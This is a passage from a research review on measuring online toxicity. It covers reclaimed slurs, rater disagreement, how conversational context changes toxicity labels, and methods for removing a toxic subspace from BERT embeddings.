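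This explains why the speaker matters so much. An echo works only if listeners can tell that the speaker rejects what he is repeating. Friends can usually assume this about a member of the targeted group, but have less reason to assume it about a stranger. An eavesdropper who misses the echo will take the word as an ordinary slur. In a later chapter, *Call me by my name*, Bianchi (2024) adds that reclaimed uses also help build a group's identity and subvert the hierarchy that the slur supports.

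Echoing is a less convincing explanation of routine uses. A student who signs up for a course in queer studies, for example, is probably not mocking anyone. Jeshion also offers an alternative view, that a reclaimed slur acquires a second meaning. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) examines the histories of "queer" and the N-word and combines the two views, arguing that the word's meaning changes but that pragmatic mechanisms such as echoing are needed to bring about the change. If she is right, successful reclamation makes toxicity partly a matter of word meaning again. "Queer" would then have two senses, as "bank" does, and context would only be needed to tell which one the speaker intends.

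Two other theories explain slurs in general, reclaimed or not, by how people use them. In *The Social Life of Slurs*, the linguist Nunberg (2016) denies that slurs have any derogatory meaning. "Kraut" and "German" describe the same people, but "Kraut" is the usual word among people who dislike Germans. A speaker who chooses "Kraut" over "German" signals that he sides with them, much as a teenager who says "mad" for "very" signals what kind of teenager she is. Nunberg thinks that slurs are derogatory because racists use them, which reverses the usual explanation.

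Bolinger (2017), in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, also starts from the speaker's choice. A speaker who chooses a slur when a neutral word is available signals approval of the attitudes that go with the slur. An actor speaking a scripted line has not made that choice, so a slur on stage need not reflect on the actor. Bolinger also distinguishes between whether listeners are offended, whether their offence is reasonable given what they know, and whether the speaker has done something that warrants it. A toxicity score based on raters' votes measures only whether people are offended.

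Both theories have to explain why the signal is hard to take back. People can normally cancel what they imply, as in "Some boys left, in fact all of them did". But "He's an S, though I have nothing against Gs" is hardly better than "He's an S". This may be because signals of allegiance are generally hard to cancel. For example, someone who wears a team's shirt but denies supporting the team will convince few people.

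### The same post from two authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the author's identity matters. They selected Twitter posts by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, choosing posts that seemed to use a slur without malice but that Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a gap, as in "intergenerational ___ friendships are soooo important", and filled the resulting 109 templates with eight slurs for LGBTQ people.

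Six transgender and non-binary raters judged the posts, with two raters per post. They judged each post once as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. They found 15.5% of the posts harmful when they imagined an insider as the author and 82.4% when they imagined an outsider.

Part of that gap comes from the raters' instructions, which defined harm differently for insiders and outsiders. Most of the criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, applied only to outsiders. A post by an insider was harmful if it gave someone reasonable cause to fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The raters still had to use their own judgement in applying these criteria, and they were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, recalled hearing it or objected to it. That leniency fits the distinction between use and mention.

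Which of the eight slurs a post contained explained at most 5% of the variation in the raters' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in the scores from three language models that had no information about the author. The human result doesn't show that words are irrelevant, because every post contained a slur and the raters never saw a version with the neutral counterpart.

The models did poorly with insiders' posts. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Giving it a note about the author's identity and four worked examples raised that share to 31%. The models did poorly even when a post showed that its author belonged to the group, for example by saying "some of us". All three models are now obsolete.

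In a competition early in 2026, described in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) gave 19 teams social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English from a collection of 4,983. The task was to decide whether each post used an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way. Scores were F1 averages, which penalise missed cases and false alarms in each category and reach 1 for perfect answers. The best scores were 0.90 for Italian, 0.78 for Spanish and 0.64 for English. The winning English system used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with information from a database of reclaimed terms.

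The low English score may be due more to the labels than to the systems. Five people rated each post, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.16 for English, against 0.60 for Italian. In one English post, the writer says they use a certain word only when working on cars, because trans people are too fabulous for abbreviations. Most of the raters called this a reclaimed use, but while the post is affectionate, it is hard to say whether it reclaims anything.

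Information about the author did not reliably improve the score, though it should if the speaker's identity matters so much. The Italian and Spanish posts came with the authors' profile biographies, and adding these lowered the score in more than half of the comparisons and never raised it by much more than 0.03. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a language model guess from the post and biography whether each author was affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They trained part of their system on these guesses, and it did no better than a simpler one that read the same text. Several teams blamed the biographies, which often contain phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid". These results suggest that such profiles are a poor guide to identity, but knowing the author's identity might still help. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that guessing strangers' sexuality also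 raises a privacy problem.

Ferrando and colleagues think that reclaimed uses were easier to identify in Italian partly because some words were almost enough to tell whether a use was reclaimed. In the test posts, one variant spelling of an Italian slur was reclaimed in all 32 cases, while "trans" was reclaimed in only 5 of 456. Reclamation depends on the speaker, but it can also correlate with particular words, which a system can use to detect it.

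### Who is judging

Raters also differ from one another. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. One of the posts, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", contains no offensive word. Another uses an offensive word but attacks nobody, complaining that mosquito bites "fucking hurt". The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

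The more a participant denied racial inequality or resented minorities, the less offensive they found posts that were prejudiced against Black people (a correlation of −0.51). Participants who thought that hate speech harms its targets found these posts more offensive (0.45). Participants' race made less difference. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

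Participants with traditional values found swearing more offensive (0.25), and so did conservatives (0.17), although conservatives had found the prejudiced posts less offensive (−0.37). How sensitive people are relative to each other depends on the kind of post, so it would be wrong to rank them from sensitive to insensitive and correct for their rank.

In a second study, designed to be closer to the way companies collect labels, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations for prejudiced posts were in the same direction as in the first study, but fewer were statistically significant. Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for these posts with the participants' ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for participants who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and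 the researchers call the comparison a pilot, so it only weakly suggests that Perspective reflects some people's views more than others'.

Annotators' instructions matter as well as their beliefs. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 posts from each of three collections under three guidelines. Under the strict guideline, a post was offensive if it contained an offensive word and normal if it did not. Under the relaxed one, they could consider what the post could mean. Under the third, they judged whether the post would still be offensive if a member of the group it concerned had written it.

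For posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains a lot of implied prejudice, the strict labels, meant to reflect only the words used, matched the original labels just 54% of the time. The relaxed labels matched them 86% of the time, so the original raters had evidently considered more than the vocabulary. One Detoxify model showed the opposite pattern, agreeing with the strict labels on 83% of the posts and with the relaxed labels on 58%, so it seems to rely more on individual words than the human raters did. The sample was small, with three people labelling 100 posts. They also found it hard to look only at words. Under the strict guideline, they labelled a degrading joke about a girl and a washing machine offensive, although they note that it contains no toxic word.

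Imagining an author from the group changed few labels in this collection, where the relaxed and in-group labels agreed on 96% of the posts. Dorn and colleagues found a large effect of authorship because they selected posts with reclaimed slurs and made authorship part of their definition. In a broader collection, the author's identity may seldom change the label.

Communities also set their own standards. TikTok's rules, as Gligorić and colleagues quote them, forbid answering harassment with harassment but exempt "non-harassing counter speech", and Facebook advises publishers on how to write counterspeech that moderators will not mistake for hate. A forum for boxing fans may welcome banter that a bereavement group would ban. Two moderators can therefore agree on what an author meant and still reach different decisions because they enforce different rules.

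### Toxic by whose standards

The contextual view has a moderate and a stronger form. The moderate claim is that context determines what the speaker did, such as insulting someone, quoting an insult, making a joke or greeting a friend. Once people know this, they may all agree about whether the remark was toxic. For example, a moderator who learns that "Keep the hell out" answers a question about a film title has no further reason to dispute whether it is toxic. The stronger claim is that whether a remark is toxic still depends on the norms of some person or group, even when people know everything about the situation.

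Counterspeech and sarcasm support the moderate claim, and so do reclaimed slurs, at least where listeners agree about what the speaker is doing. The stronger claim relies on disagreements like those that Sap and colleagues recorded among raters who saw the same posts. But disagreement alone doesn't prove it, because some of the raters may be wrong. People who deny that racial inequality exists may be bad judges of racist remarks, as tone-deaf people are bad judges of singing. Sap and colleagues seem undecided, since they call the task "inherently subjective" but also write that Perspective "underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts", which implies that a post's toxicity has a correct value.

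The usual definition of toxicity fits the stronger claim rather well, because people leave discussions for different reasons and the definition does not specify whose reactions count.

One objection is that the stronger claim leaves nothing to measure. If every label is correct by somebody's standards, neither a label nor a classifier can be wrong. Averaging the labels does not solve this problem. Suppose half the raters object to all swearing but never to insinuation, and the other half object to insinuation but never to swearing. A friendly post with a swear word and a polite post that insinuates something racist would both score 0.5, although no rater is undecided about either. Pavlopoulos and colleagues take a practical approach, leaving such "epistemological questions" largely unanswered where they do not prevent people from using classifiers. That is reasonable for someone running a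 forum, but it leaves the meaning of the score unexplained.

Even if toxicity is relative, researchers can measure it once they say what it is relative to. Chocolate is toxic to dogs in amounts that are harmless to humans, but that does not make its toxicity a matter of opinion. Likewise, a researcher can ask what share of a named group would call a post harmful under a stated definition, and the answer can be wrong. Dorn and colleagues come close to this by using a written definition and raters from the communities concerned. Their raters agreed on 83% of the posts when they imagined an insider as the author and on 69.5% when they imagined an outsider.

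Stating the norm does not guarantee that raters will agree. Arhin and colleagues expected their guidelines to bring raters closer together, but this mostly did not happen. All raters agreed on 64% to 67% of the posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus under the new guidelines, compared with 75% for the original labels. Even when a group is divided, though, the share of its members who object is still a fact about the group. Sap and colleagues recommend predicting how opinions are distributed instead of forcing a majority verdict, and reporting who the raters were and what they believed.

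Vote shares, which Wulczyn and colleagues used for personal attacks, show how many raters objected to a comment, but usually nobody says which population the raters represent. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, white raters supplied 80% of the labels, and Black raters disagreed with the final label 17.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for white raters. A majority label in that corpus mostly reflects the standards of white raters, whether or not anyone intended that.

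Measuring people's judgments of toxicity cannot determine whose standards to adopt. If a survey found that transgender raters consider a post harmless and a general sample considers it toxic, a platform would still have to choose between them. Researchers face the same choice when they use labelled posts to find a toxic direction in a language model. The direction would probably have more to do with swearing if the labels came from the traditionalists in Sap and colleagues' study, and more to do with prejudice if they came from the participants who worried most about hate speech.

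## How often context changes people's judgement

If toxicity belonged to words alone, people would judge a post the same way whether or not they had read the post it answers. Researchers can test this by showing some raters a post alone and others the same post with the one it answers. In the two founding studies, about one yes-or-no label in twenty changed, and in a set of tweets about one in eight did. These numbers are hard to interpret because the studies differ on whether context mostly raises or lowers toxicity, and because two groups of raters will disagree about some posts even when both see the same thing.

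### Wikipedia comments

For their 2020 study, Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages and recruited two groups of paid raters. One group of 23 people saw only the comment, while another group of 19 also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Nobody was in both groups, so raters judging a comment alone could not remember its context. Three people from each group rated each comment, and the majority decided its label.

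The raters without context called 11 comments toxic, and the raters with context called 16 toxic. Labels differed between the two groups for 13 comments (5.2%), with nine changing from nontoxic to toxic and four from toxic to nontoxic. The researchers report a statistically significant rise, but the nine-to-four split is weak evidence that context raises toxicity ratings more often than it lowers them. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least nine of 13 changes would be rises about 13% of the time.

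The procedure may also have encouraged higher toxicity ratings in context. In trials, raters who were shown several earlier comments tended to ignore them, so the researchers asked the context group whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic than the comment they were rating. That question makes people read the parent, but it could also make them more alert to toxicity.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected ratings for 20,000 more comments. This time, to recruit enough people, they had 10,000 comments rated only without context and the other 10,000 only with it. Raters called 59 comments toxic without context (0.6%) and 151 with it (1.5%). Both samples were random, so this is much better evidence that context raised perceived toxicity on these pages, though it doesn't show how many individual judgements context changed.

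The researchers used the same comments to test whether context helps classifiers. They measured how often a classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one, so random guessing would get 50%. Perspective reached 79.3% when it read only the target comment and 81.9% when the researchers joined the parent comment to it, a difference within the margin of error. BERT, trained on comments that people had rated alone, reached 75.9% without the parent comment and between 73.3% and 74.6% in two versions that also read it. Training on labels from raters who had seen the context didn't help either.

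Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context improves classifiers, and thought this was probably because too few comments depend on it. Their test could easily have missed a modest gain, because each test set held about 30 toxic comments and the new classifiers learned from only about 35 or 90 toxic examples, depending on which labels they used.

### News comments

A year later Xenos and colleagues, whose team included four of the same researchers, took 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments. Five new raters judged each post with its parent, which the original raters had not seen, and the researchers compared the two toxicity scores:

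δ = score without context − score with context

A positive δ means that the post looked less toxic in context. One reply accused another user of "revealing your innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the original raters called it toxic. None of the new raters did after reading the parent post, which complained about people who had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same here. In the other direction, the share of raters who called "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 36.6% to 80% when raters saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable."

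Scores changed for 33.9% of the posts, falling for 24.3% and rising for 9.6%. But most changes were small, and only 5.3% of the posts got a different yes-or-no label.

Xenos and colleagues also ran Perspective on the posts, with and without the parent, and compared its scores with those of the raters who had seen the context. Across all 10,000 posts, including the parent made no visible difference. It reduced Perspective's error only among posts whose human score had changed by at least 0.2 in context. This suggests that the earlier null result came partly from averaging over thousands of posts for which context is irrelevant. But raters had scored most of the context-sensitive posts as less toxic in context, so the parent could also have reduced the error merely by diluting the insult and lowering Perspective's score, even if Perspective made no use of the parent's meaning.

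Xenos and colleagues proposed a task called context-sensitivity estimation, in which a model predicts δ. Their best model, based on BERT, was off by 9.2 percentage points on average, compared with 11.6 for always predicting the mean. Its only input was the target post, and simple ways of adding the parent post didn't improve it. They think people can often tell from a reply such as "NO!!" that they need to see what it answers. The model may also have learned to recognise posts that raters disagree about, whose scores are likely to change whatever the second group sees.

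### Changes that come from the raters

Suppose that 2% of all possible raters would call a certain post toxic, and that reading the parent changes nobody's mind. A panel of ten judges the post alone and a panel of five judges it in context. The chance that nobody on either panel objects is 0.98¹⁵, or 73.9%, and then both scores are 0. The scores also match if two of the ten and one of the five object, since both are then 0.2, but the chance of that is only about 0.1%:

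P(same score) ≈ 0.739 + 0.001 = 0.740

So the two scores would differ about 26% of the time even if context had no effect. The score would also fall more often than it rose, in about 16.5% of cases compared with 9.5%, because the larger panel is more likely to include a lone objector. Xenos and colleagues observed falls in 24.3% of cases and rises in 9.6%.

The 2% is only an illustration. Some posts would offend nobody, so their scores would never differ. If 10% of raters would object to a post, its scores would differ 73% of the time. Even so, a large part of the 33.9% could be noise, so it can't be taken as the share of posts whose toxicity depends on context. Part of the surplus of falls over rises could also be noise.

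How much chance can explain depends on the size of the panels, and the sources conflict about that size. Xenos and colleagues describe ten original raters per post, but one of the scores they print, 36.6%, is impossible with ten. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that 66% of 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments had exactly four raters. With panels of four and five, the scores in the 2% example differ about 17% of the time, and rises are slightly more common than falls. Chance would then explain less of what Xenos and colleagues found.

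Yes-or-no labels are more reliable for posts that hardly anyone objects to, because a lone objector cannot change the majority verdict, but they are unreliable for posts that divide people. If 40% of raters would object to a post, a panel of ten and a panel of five will reach different verdicts about 45% of the time, counting a tie as toxic.

The 2020 study used panels of three, which are noisier still. If one rater in ten would object to each comment, with or without context, two such panels would reach different verdicts on 5.4% of comments, or about 14 in 250. Pavlopoulos and colleagues counted 13. Chance could therefore produce a count like theirs, although real comments vary in how many raters would object to them, so this doesn't prove that the changes were noise. A net shift towards or away from "toxic" would be better evidence that context matters, because chance is equally likely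 to change labels in either direction when the panels are the same size and drawn from the same pool of people.

### Tweets rated twice

The clearest net shift in judgement comes from a Twitter study, *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021). The researchers started from about 100,000 labelled tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018, and recovered the preceding conversation for 8,018 of them. Three crowd workers judged whether each tweet was abusive after reading the earlier tweets. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets without seeing the conversation.

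The workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it. The worker pool, guidelines and panel size stayed the same, so random disagreement or a change of raters is unlikely to explain such a large fall. A typical example, "I'm fucking hanging up now", sounds aggressive without the previous tweet, a joke about phoning somebody who hasn't answered an email.

This example fits a wider pattern. Menini and colleagues checked each tweet against a list of profanities and measured how strongly swearing was associated with an abusive label, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.77 when raters saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. The view that toxicity belongs to words therefore describes these raters' judgements fairly well when they see a tweet alone, but much less well when they see its context.

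Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, asked why the labels had changed. They counted 1,070 changed tweets, which they give as 12% of the set, though 1,070 of 8,018 is 13%. In 81% of these cases the label went from toxic to nontoxic. One of the three researchers read all 1,070 and sorted them:

| Reason for the change | Share |
| --- | --- |
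| Readers needed the context to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The label without context was wrong, and context was unimportant | 21% |
| The label with context was wrong, and context was unimportant | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the label was arbitrary | 14% |

So context was unimportant in 31% of the changes. If the 55% figure is right, context was needed to explain the changed labels of about 590 tweets, or 7% of the total. This estimate rests on one person's reading and leaves out tweets that needed context but happened to get the same label twice. Still, this is the only one of these studies that tries to separate real effects of context from mistakes.

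The researchers examined 250 of the changes. When a tweet went from toxic to nontoxic, the conversation was usually neutral (69%), and the swearing often served only as emphasis. For example, one user responded to news that a missing man had been found inside a python by cheering on mongooses for "fuckin em up", where "em" meant snakes. When a tweet went from nontoxic to toxic, the conversation was most often negative (42%), and politics was a common subject.

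Menini and colleagues also trained classifiers on both sets of labels. BERT's F1 score was 0.89 out of 1 when it read single tweets and predicted the labels given without context. It was at most 0.77 when BERT also read the conversation and predicted the labels given with context. The gap remained after the researchers gave both sets the same number of abusive tweets. Both the input and the labels changed, so the gap doesn't show that reading the conversation worsened BERT's predictions. The labels given with context may be harder to predict, since swearing is a poorer guide to them.

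### Whether context raises or lowers toxicity

*Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse in conversations, contrasts the rise on Wikipedia with the fall on Twitter and takes the conflict as a sign of how complex context is. The news comments side with the tweets. Yue reanalysed 9,903 of the posts from Xenos and colleagues and calculated the share that at least half the raters called toxic, which supplies the third row here:

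| Study | Texts | Labels changed | Toxic without context | Toxic with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 20,000 Wikipedia comments | unknown | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | 5.3% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13% | 18% | 10% |

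(The fall of six points for news comments is larger than 5.3% of changed labels allows, possibly because Yue counts ties as toxic.)

The studies probably disagree partly because they started with different shares of text rated toxic without context. If raters find only 0.6% of comments toxic, context can hardly lower the figure, but it can reveal sarcasm and insinuation in comments that look polite. There is much more room for a decrease when raters find 18% of tweets abusive, many of them because of swearing that may seem acceptable in context.

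The fall for news comments is less certain than the fall for tweets. Xenos and colleagues compared new raters with people who had rated the posts years earlier on another platform, and they didn't ask any of the new raters to judge the posts without context. If the new raters were more tolerant in general, some of the fall isn't due to context. With the tweets, different raters and instructions lowered the share rated abusive or hateful by about a quarter, even though neither group saw the conversation. The share was 24% of the 8,018 tweets in the original labels and 18% when Menini and colleagues had them rated again without context.

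Two later studies make it look unlikely that context generally shifts judgements in one direction. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) used 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Raters who saw the title and image of the original post judged more of the samples toxic than raters who saw only the comment. But the researchers asked raters to judge each sample as a whole, so an offensive image could have made a harmless comment count as toxic.

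For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had a language model write surrounding comments for statements about minorities. The share of statements that raters called toxic was 40% both with and without these comments. Context still changed judgements, but the changes partly cancelled out. It tended to make statements about Muslims, Black people and women look toxic, and statements about Asian and Jewish people look harmless. Because the comments were deliberately a mix of harmful and benign, the results don't show how often real conversations have either effect.

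### Rare among which posts

The figure of about 5% is a share of all posts, most of which are harmless with or without context. Context changes judgements far more often among posts that look toxic. By Yue's figures, at least five in six of the news comments that the original raters called toxic lost that label when different raters saw them in context, though the change of raters may explain part of this. About 59% of the tweets labelled abusive also lost that label in context. A moderator who mainly reviews posts flagged by a filter will therefore meet context-sensitive cases much more often than someone who reads posts at random.

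Xenos and colleagues used their BERT model to pick the 250 posts in Civil Comments that seemed most likely to depend on context, and drew another 250 at random. They counted a post as context-sensitive if its score fell by more than the combined standard errors of the two panels. Of the chosen posts, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random ones. Posts can pass this test by chance, so both figures are probably too high, but the difference shows how strongly the rate depends on the sample.

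Several of the selected posts that the researchers quote are about homosexuality. One mocks the idea of "gay" animals by asking whether they go to Madonna concerts. 60% of raters called it toxic when they saw it alone, but none did when they saw that it answered a claim about animals, gay sex and natural law. Pavlopoulos and colleagues likewise warn that context may matter more for particular topics, for sarcasm and for communities that are often targets of abuse. A random sample of Wikipedia discussions, where people mostly argue about articles, contains few comments of these kinds.

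The amount of context may also matter, but its effect is hard to isolate. In the study by Menini and colleagues, workers who saw one earlier tweet called 12% of the tweets abusive, while those who saw six or more called 6% abusive. The researchers take this as a sign that longer context makes tweets look more innocent. But tweets from the longer threads already looked less abusive without context, with 14% labelled abusive against 20% in the short threads. Relative to these starting points, context reduced abusive labels by 42% in the short threads and 56% in the long ones, so length may have helped, but by less than the raw figures suggest. A proper test would show workers different amounts of the same conversation.

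Menini and colleagues could retrieve 55% of the non-abusive tweets in the original collection but only 38% of the abusive ones, because users had deleted tweets and Twitter had suspended accounts. The missing tweets may well include the worst abuse, which people would be least likely to excuse after seeing the context.

### A design that would settle the rate

A reliable estimate of how often context changes judgement would require repeat ratings under identical conditions. Researchers would draw replies at random from several platforms and recruit all the raters from one pool at the same time. Each reply would go to four randomly assigned panels of equal size, two that see it alone and two that see it with its parent post. Disagreement between two panels that saw the same version is noise, which researchers could subtract from the disagreement between panels that saw different versions.

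Let p be the share of all possible raters who would object to a post without context, and q the share who would object with it. If each panel has n raters, the average squared difference between a score without context and a score with it is

(p − q)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n

Two panels without context differ by 2p(1 − p)/n on the same measure, and two panels with context differ by 2q(1 − q)/n. The average of these equals the noise term in the formula, so subtracting it leaves (p − q)², the part of the difference that context causes. This works even with small panels if the results are averaged over many posts.

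Counting the posts whose scores change with context is more expensive, because researchers have to judge each post separately. With 50 raters per panel, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 0.1, so a shift of 20 percentage points would usually be detectable. To save money, researchers could use large panels for only some posts, choosing more of those likely to depend on context. As long as they know each post's chance of selection, they can weight the results to estimate the rate for the whole platform. Yue uses this principle to decide which comments people should label.

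Further panels could read the whole thread, to measure the effect of more context on the same posts. Another panel should read an unrelated post in place of the parent. If people also become more lenient then, some of the apparent effect of context comes from reading more text rather than from understanding the reply.

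## Why toxic and nontoxic subspaces are hard to define

The gender recipe starts from pairs such as "he" and "she", which differ in little besides gender. Wang and colleagues, who made the first direct attempt to apply the recipe to toxicity, name three obstacles: there are a great many offensive words, whether a word offends often depends on its context, and offensive words have no inoffensive versions to pair them with.

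Bolukbasi and colleagues found a usable gender direction from ten pairs of words, but ten insults would cover very few of the ways people insult each other. A list that included "hell" or "queer" would also pick up many uses that insult nobody. Researchers can avoid both problems, at least partly, by starting from whole sentences that people have labelled toxic. But they still need something to subtract from each toxic sentence, so the lack of an inoffensive version is harder to avoid.

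### The missing counterpart

Unlike most slurs, ordinary insults have no neutral counterpart. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences without the offence but with the same meaning. For "so why would anyone believe this moron?", the workers suggested "this person" and "somebody like him". Both are polite, but they lose the original's point, that the man is stupid. For a sentence praising a ham sandwich as "the good sh*t", they wrote "Dude ham sandwich is good" and "The ham sandwich, buddy, is the bomb". Subtracting these rewrites from the original would give two different vectors, and one would include the change from "dude" to "buddy".

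The researchers asked three workers to rewrite each of 21,000 toxic sentences and had other workers check the results. Of these sentences, 12,610 (60%) had at least one rewrite that kept the meaning without the offence. Careless work explains some of the failures, but some sentences have no polite version. One example is "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists". The accusation is the sentence's whole content, so removing it would leave no meaning to keep.

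*LLM in the Loop* (2025) uses a language model instead of workers for the same task. It also discards some sentences, partly because the model refused to process them. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which adds five languages, largely avoids the problem by covering only vulgar or profane wording and leaving out deep insults and hatred.

Sentence pairs are therefore easiest to find when the toxicity is in the wording, so a direction computed from them will probably represent coarse wording better than hostile content.

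### Halfway is not far enough

Gender debiasing and detoxification also have different aims. Debiasing "nurse" is meant to place the word midway between male and female. Wang and colleagues want toxic sentences to become completely nontoxic, so they point out that moving a sentence midway between toxic and nontoxic is not enough.

Suppose that toxic sentences average +2 along some line and nontoxic sentences average −2. Projection removal moves them all to 0. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, warn that a model which can no longer tell toxic from nontoxic text might write toxic text more often. They prefer to shift the toxic sentences by the difference between the two averages, here −4, so that they also average −2. They prove that no other affine change (a linear map plus a fixed shift) that makes the averages match moves the toxic vectors less, measured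 by squared distance. *MidSteer* (2026) also treats switching a concept and erasing it as separate problems.

Projection removal sets a sentence's component along the toxicity direction to zero, so its effect depends on where zero lies relative to the two groups. If nontoxic sentences average 0 and toxic ones +2, it moves the toxic sentences to the nontoxic average. If the averages are +3 and +5, zero lies well outside both groups, and nobody can predict how a model will process a vector there.

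### From blanks to components

Wang and colleagues blanked out the words that most raised a toxicity classifier's estimate, rather than rewriting whole sentences. "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think" has nine words, so the procedure makes nine copies, each with a different word blanked out, and keeps the copy with the lowest estimate, here the one without "idiot". While the estimate remains above 0.25, the procedure blanks out another word in the same way. It also discards versions whose vectors are too far from the original's.

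The procedure makes mistakes. It removes "stupid" and "hateful" from "Another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer" but leaves "clueless", and it removes only one "pathetic" from "simply pathetic really pathetic". Wang and colleagues argue that principal component analysis can tolerate these mistakes because it reduces noise. Their argument is reasonable if the mistakes are random.

A feature that every pair shares is a bigger problem, because averaging can't remove it. Each toxic sentence has a word where its partner has a blank, so the difference between their vectors reflects the blank as well as the insult. BERT was also trained largely to predict blanked-out words, so its vector for "you're a complete ___" may still reflect how likely the missing word is to be an insult. Blanking out harmless words in other sentences would be a useful control, since any direction that also appeared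 there would have little to do with toxicity.

BERT then turns both versions of each sentence into vectors. Subtracting the masked version's vector from the original's gives a toxic difference, and subtracting in the opposite order gives its reverse. Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on all the differences and their reverses, kept 32 components and chose seven of them as the toxic subspace to project out.

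### A line has no toxic end

Given n differences dᵢ and their reverses, principal component analysis finds the unit vector v that maximises

Σ (dᵢ·v)² + Σ (−dᵢ·v)² = 2 Σ (dᵢ·v)²

Squaring removes the minus sign, so the reverses contribute exactly what the original differences do. A component that fits the change from nontoxic to toxic fits the opposite change equally well. Nor does it matter whether the analysis returns v or −v, because projection removal subtracts the same thing either way:

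(h·v)v = (h·(−v))(−v)

Including the reverses preserves the average toxic difference, which is the most obvious candidate for a toxic direction because it is what the pairs have in common. Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts the average from the data, so without the reverses it would remove this difference. With them, the average is zero and the subtraction removes nothing. Wang and colleagues considered using only the toxic differences and correcting for the average afterwards, but they feared that an average from the training data would not suit new sentences.

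They describe some components as responsible for toxicity and others for nontoxicity. The algebra leaves no room for that distinction, so a selection rule has to supply it. For each component, the rule compares two errors. One is the error in reproducing the toxic difference from the toxic sentence's projection, which should be small. The other is the error in reproducing the reverse difference from the masked sentence's projection, which should be large. Let t be the vector of a toxic sentence and m the vector of its masked version. The parts of the errors at right angles to v are equal, so they cancel:

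(toxic error)² − (reverse error)² = (m·v)² − (t·v)²

The rule therefore prefers components on which the masked sentences are closer to zero than the toxic ones. This is sensible because projection removal sets every sentence's value on a component to zero, but the masked sentences may still be far from zero. For the first component in the Wikipedia data, the published errors imply that the masked sentences were on average about 70% as far from zero as the toxic ones, so removing that component doesn't simply move toxic sentences to where the masked ones are.

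Wang and colleagues found the rule reliable only for the first few components. They could use it for all seven in the Wikipedia data. But they chose by trial and error after the third component for Civil Comments and after the second for Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of web sentences that Perspective scored for toxicity. They tuned these choices on the same sentences they used to report results within each corpus.

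### What the classifiers reported

To test the subspace, Wang and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier for each corpus. Each classifier was a single linear layer on top of BERT's fixed vectors. They then removed the subspace from the vectors and ran the same classifier on them. Each test set had 1,000 toxic and 1,000 nontoxic sentences.

| Subspace found in | Tested on | Toxic sentences flagged before | Flagged after |
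| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 867 | 14 |
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 834 | 0 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | 890 | 98 |
| Wikipedia | Civil Comments | 834 | 3 |
| Wikipedia | Real Toxicity Prompts | 890 | 37 |
| Civil Comments | Wikipedia | 867 | 1 |
| Civil Comments | Real Toxicity Prompts | 890 | about 29 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | Civil Comments | 834 | 42 |
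| Real Toxicity Prompts | Wikipedia | 867 | 170 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the reported accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.557. The second figure doesn't match the counts, because the classifier still flagged 14 toxic and six nontoxic sentences, which gives an accuracy of 0.504. Wang and colleagues take such falls towards 0.5 as evidence that the toxicity has gone. But a classifier that calls every sentence nontoxic also scores 0.5 on a balanced test, and these classifiers called almost every sentence nontoxic.

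The transfer between corpora is the most impressive result, because a subspace that captured only the quirks of Wikipedia comments should not work on news comments. *Detoxification of Pretrained Language Models through Subspace Transformation* (Sudhakar, 2021), a master's thesis by one of the three researchers, also reports a common subspace across four language models, again based on a drop in classification accuracy.

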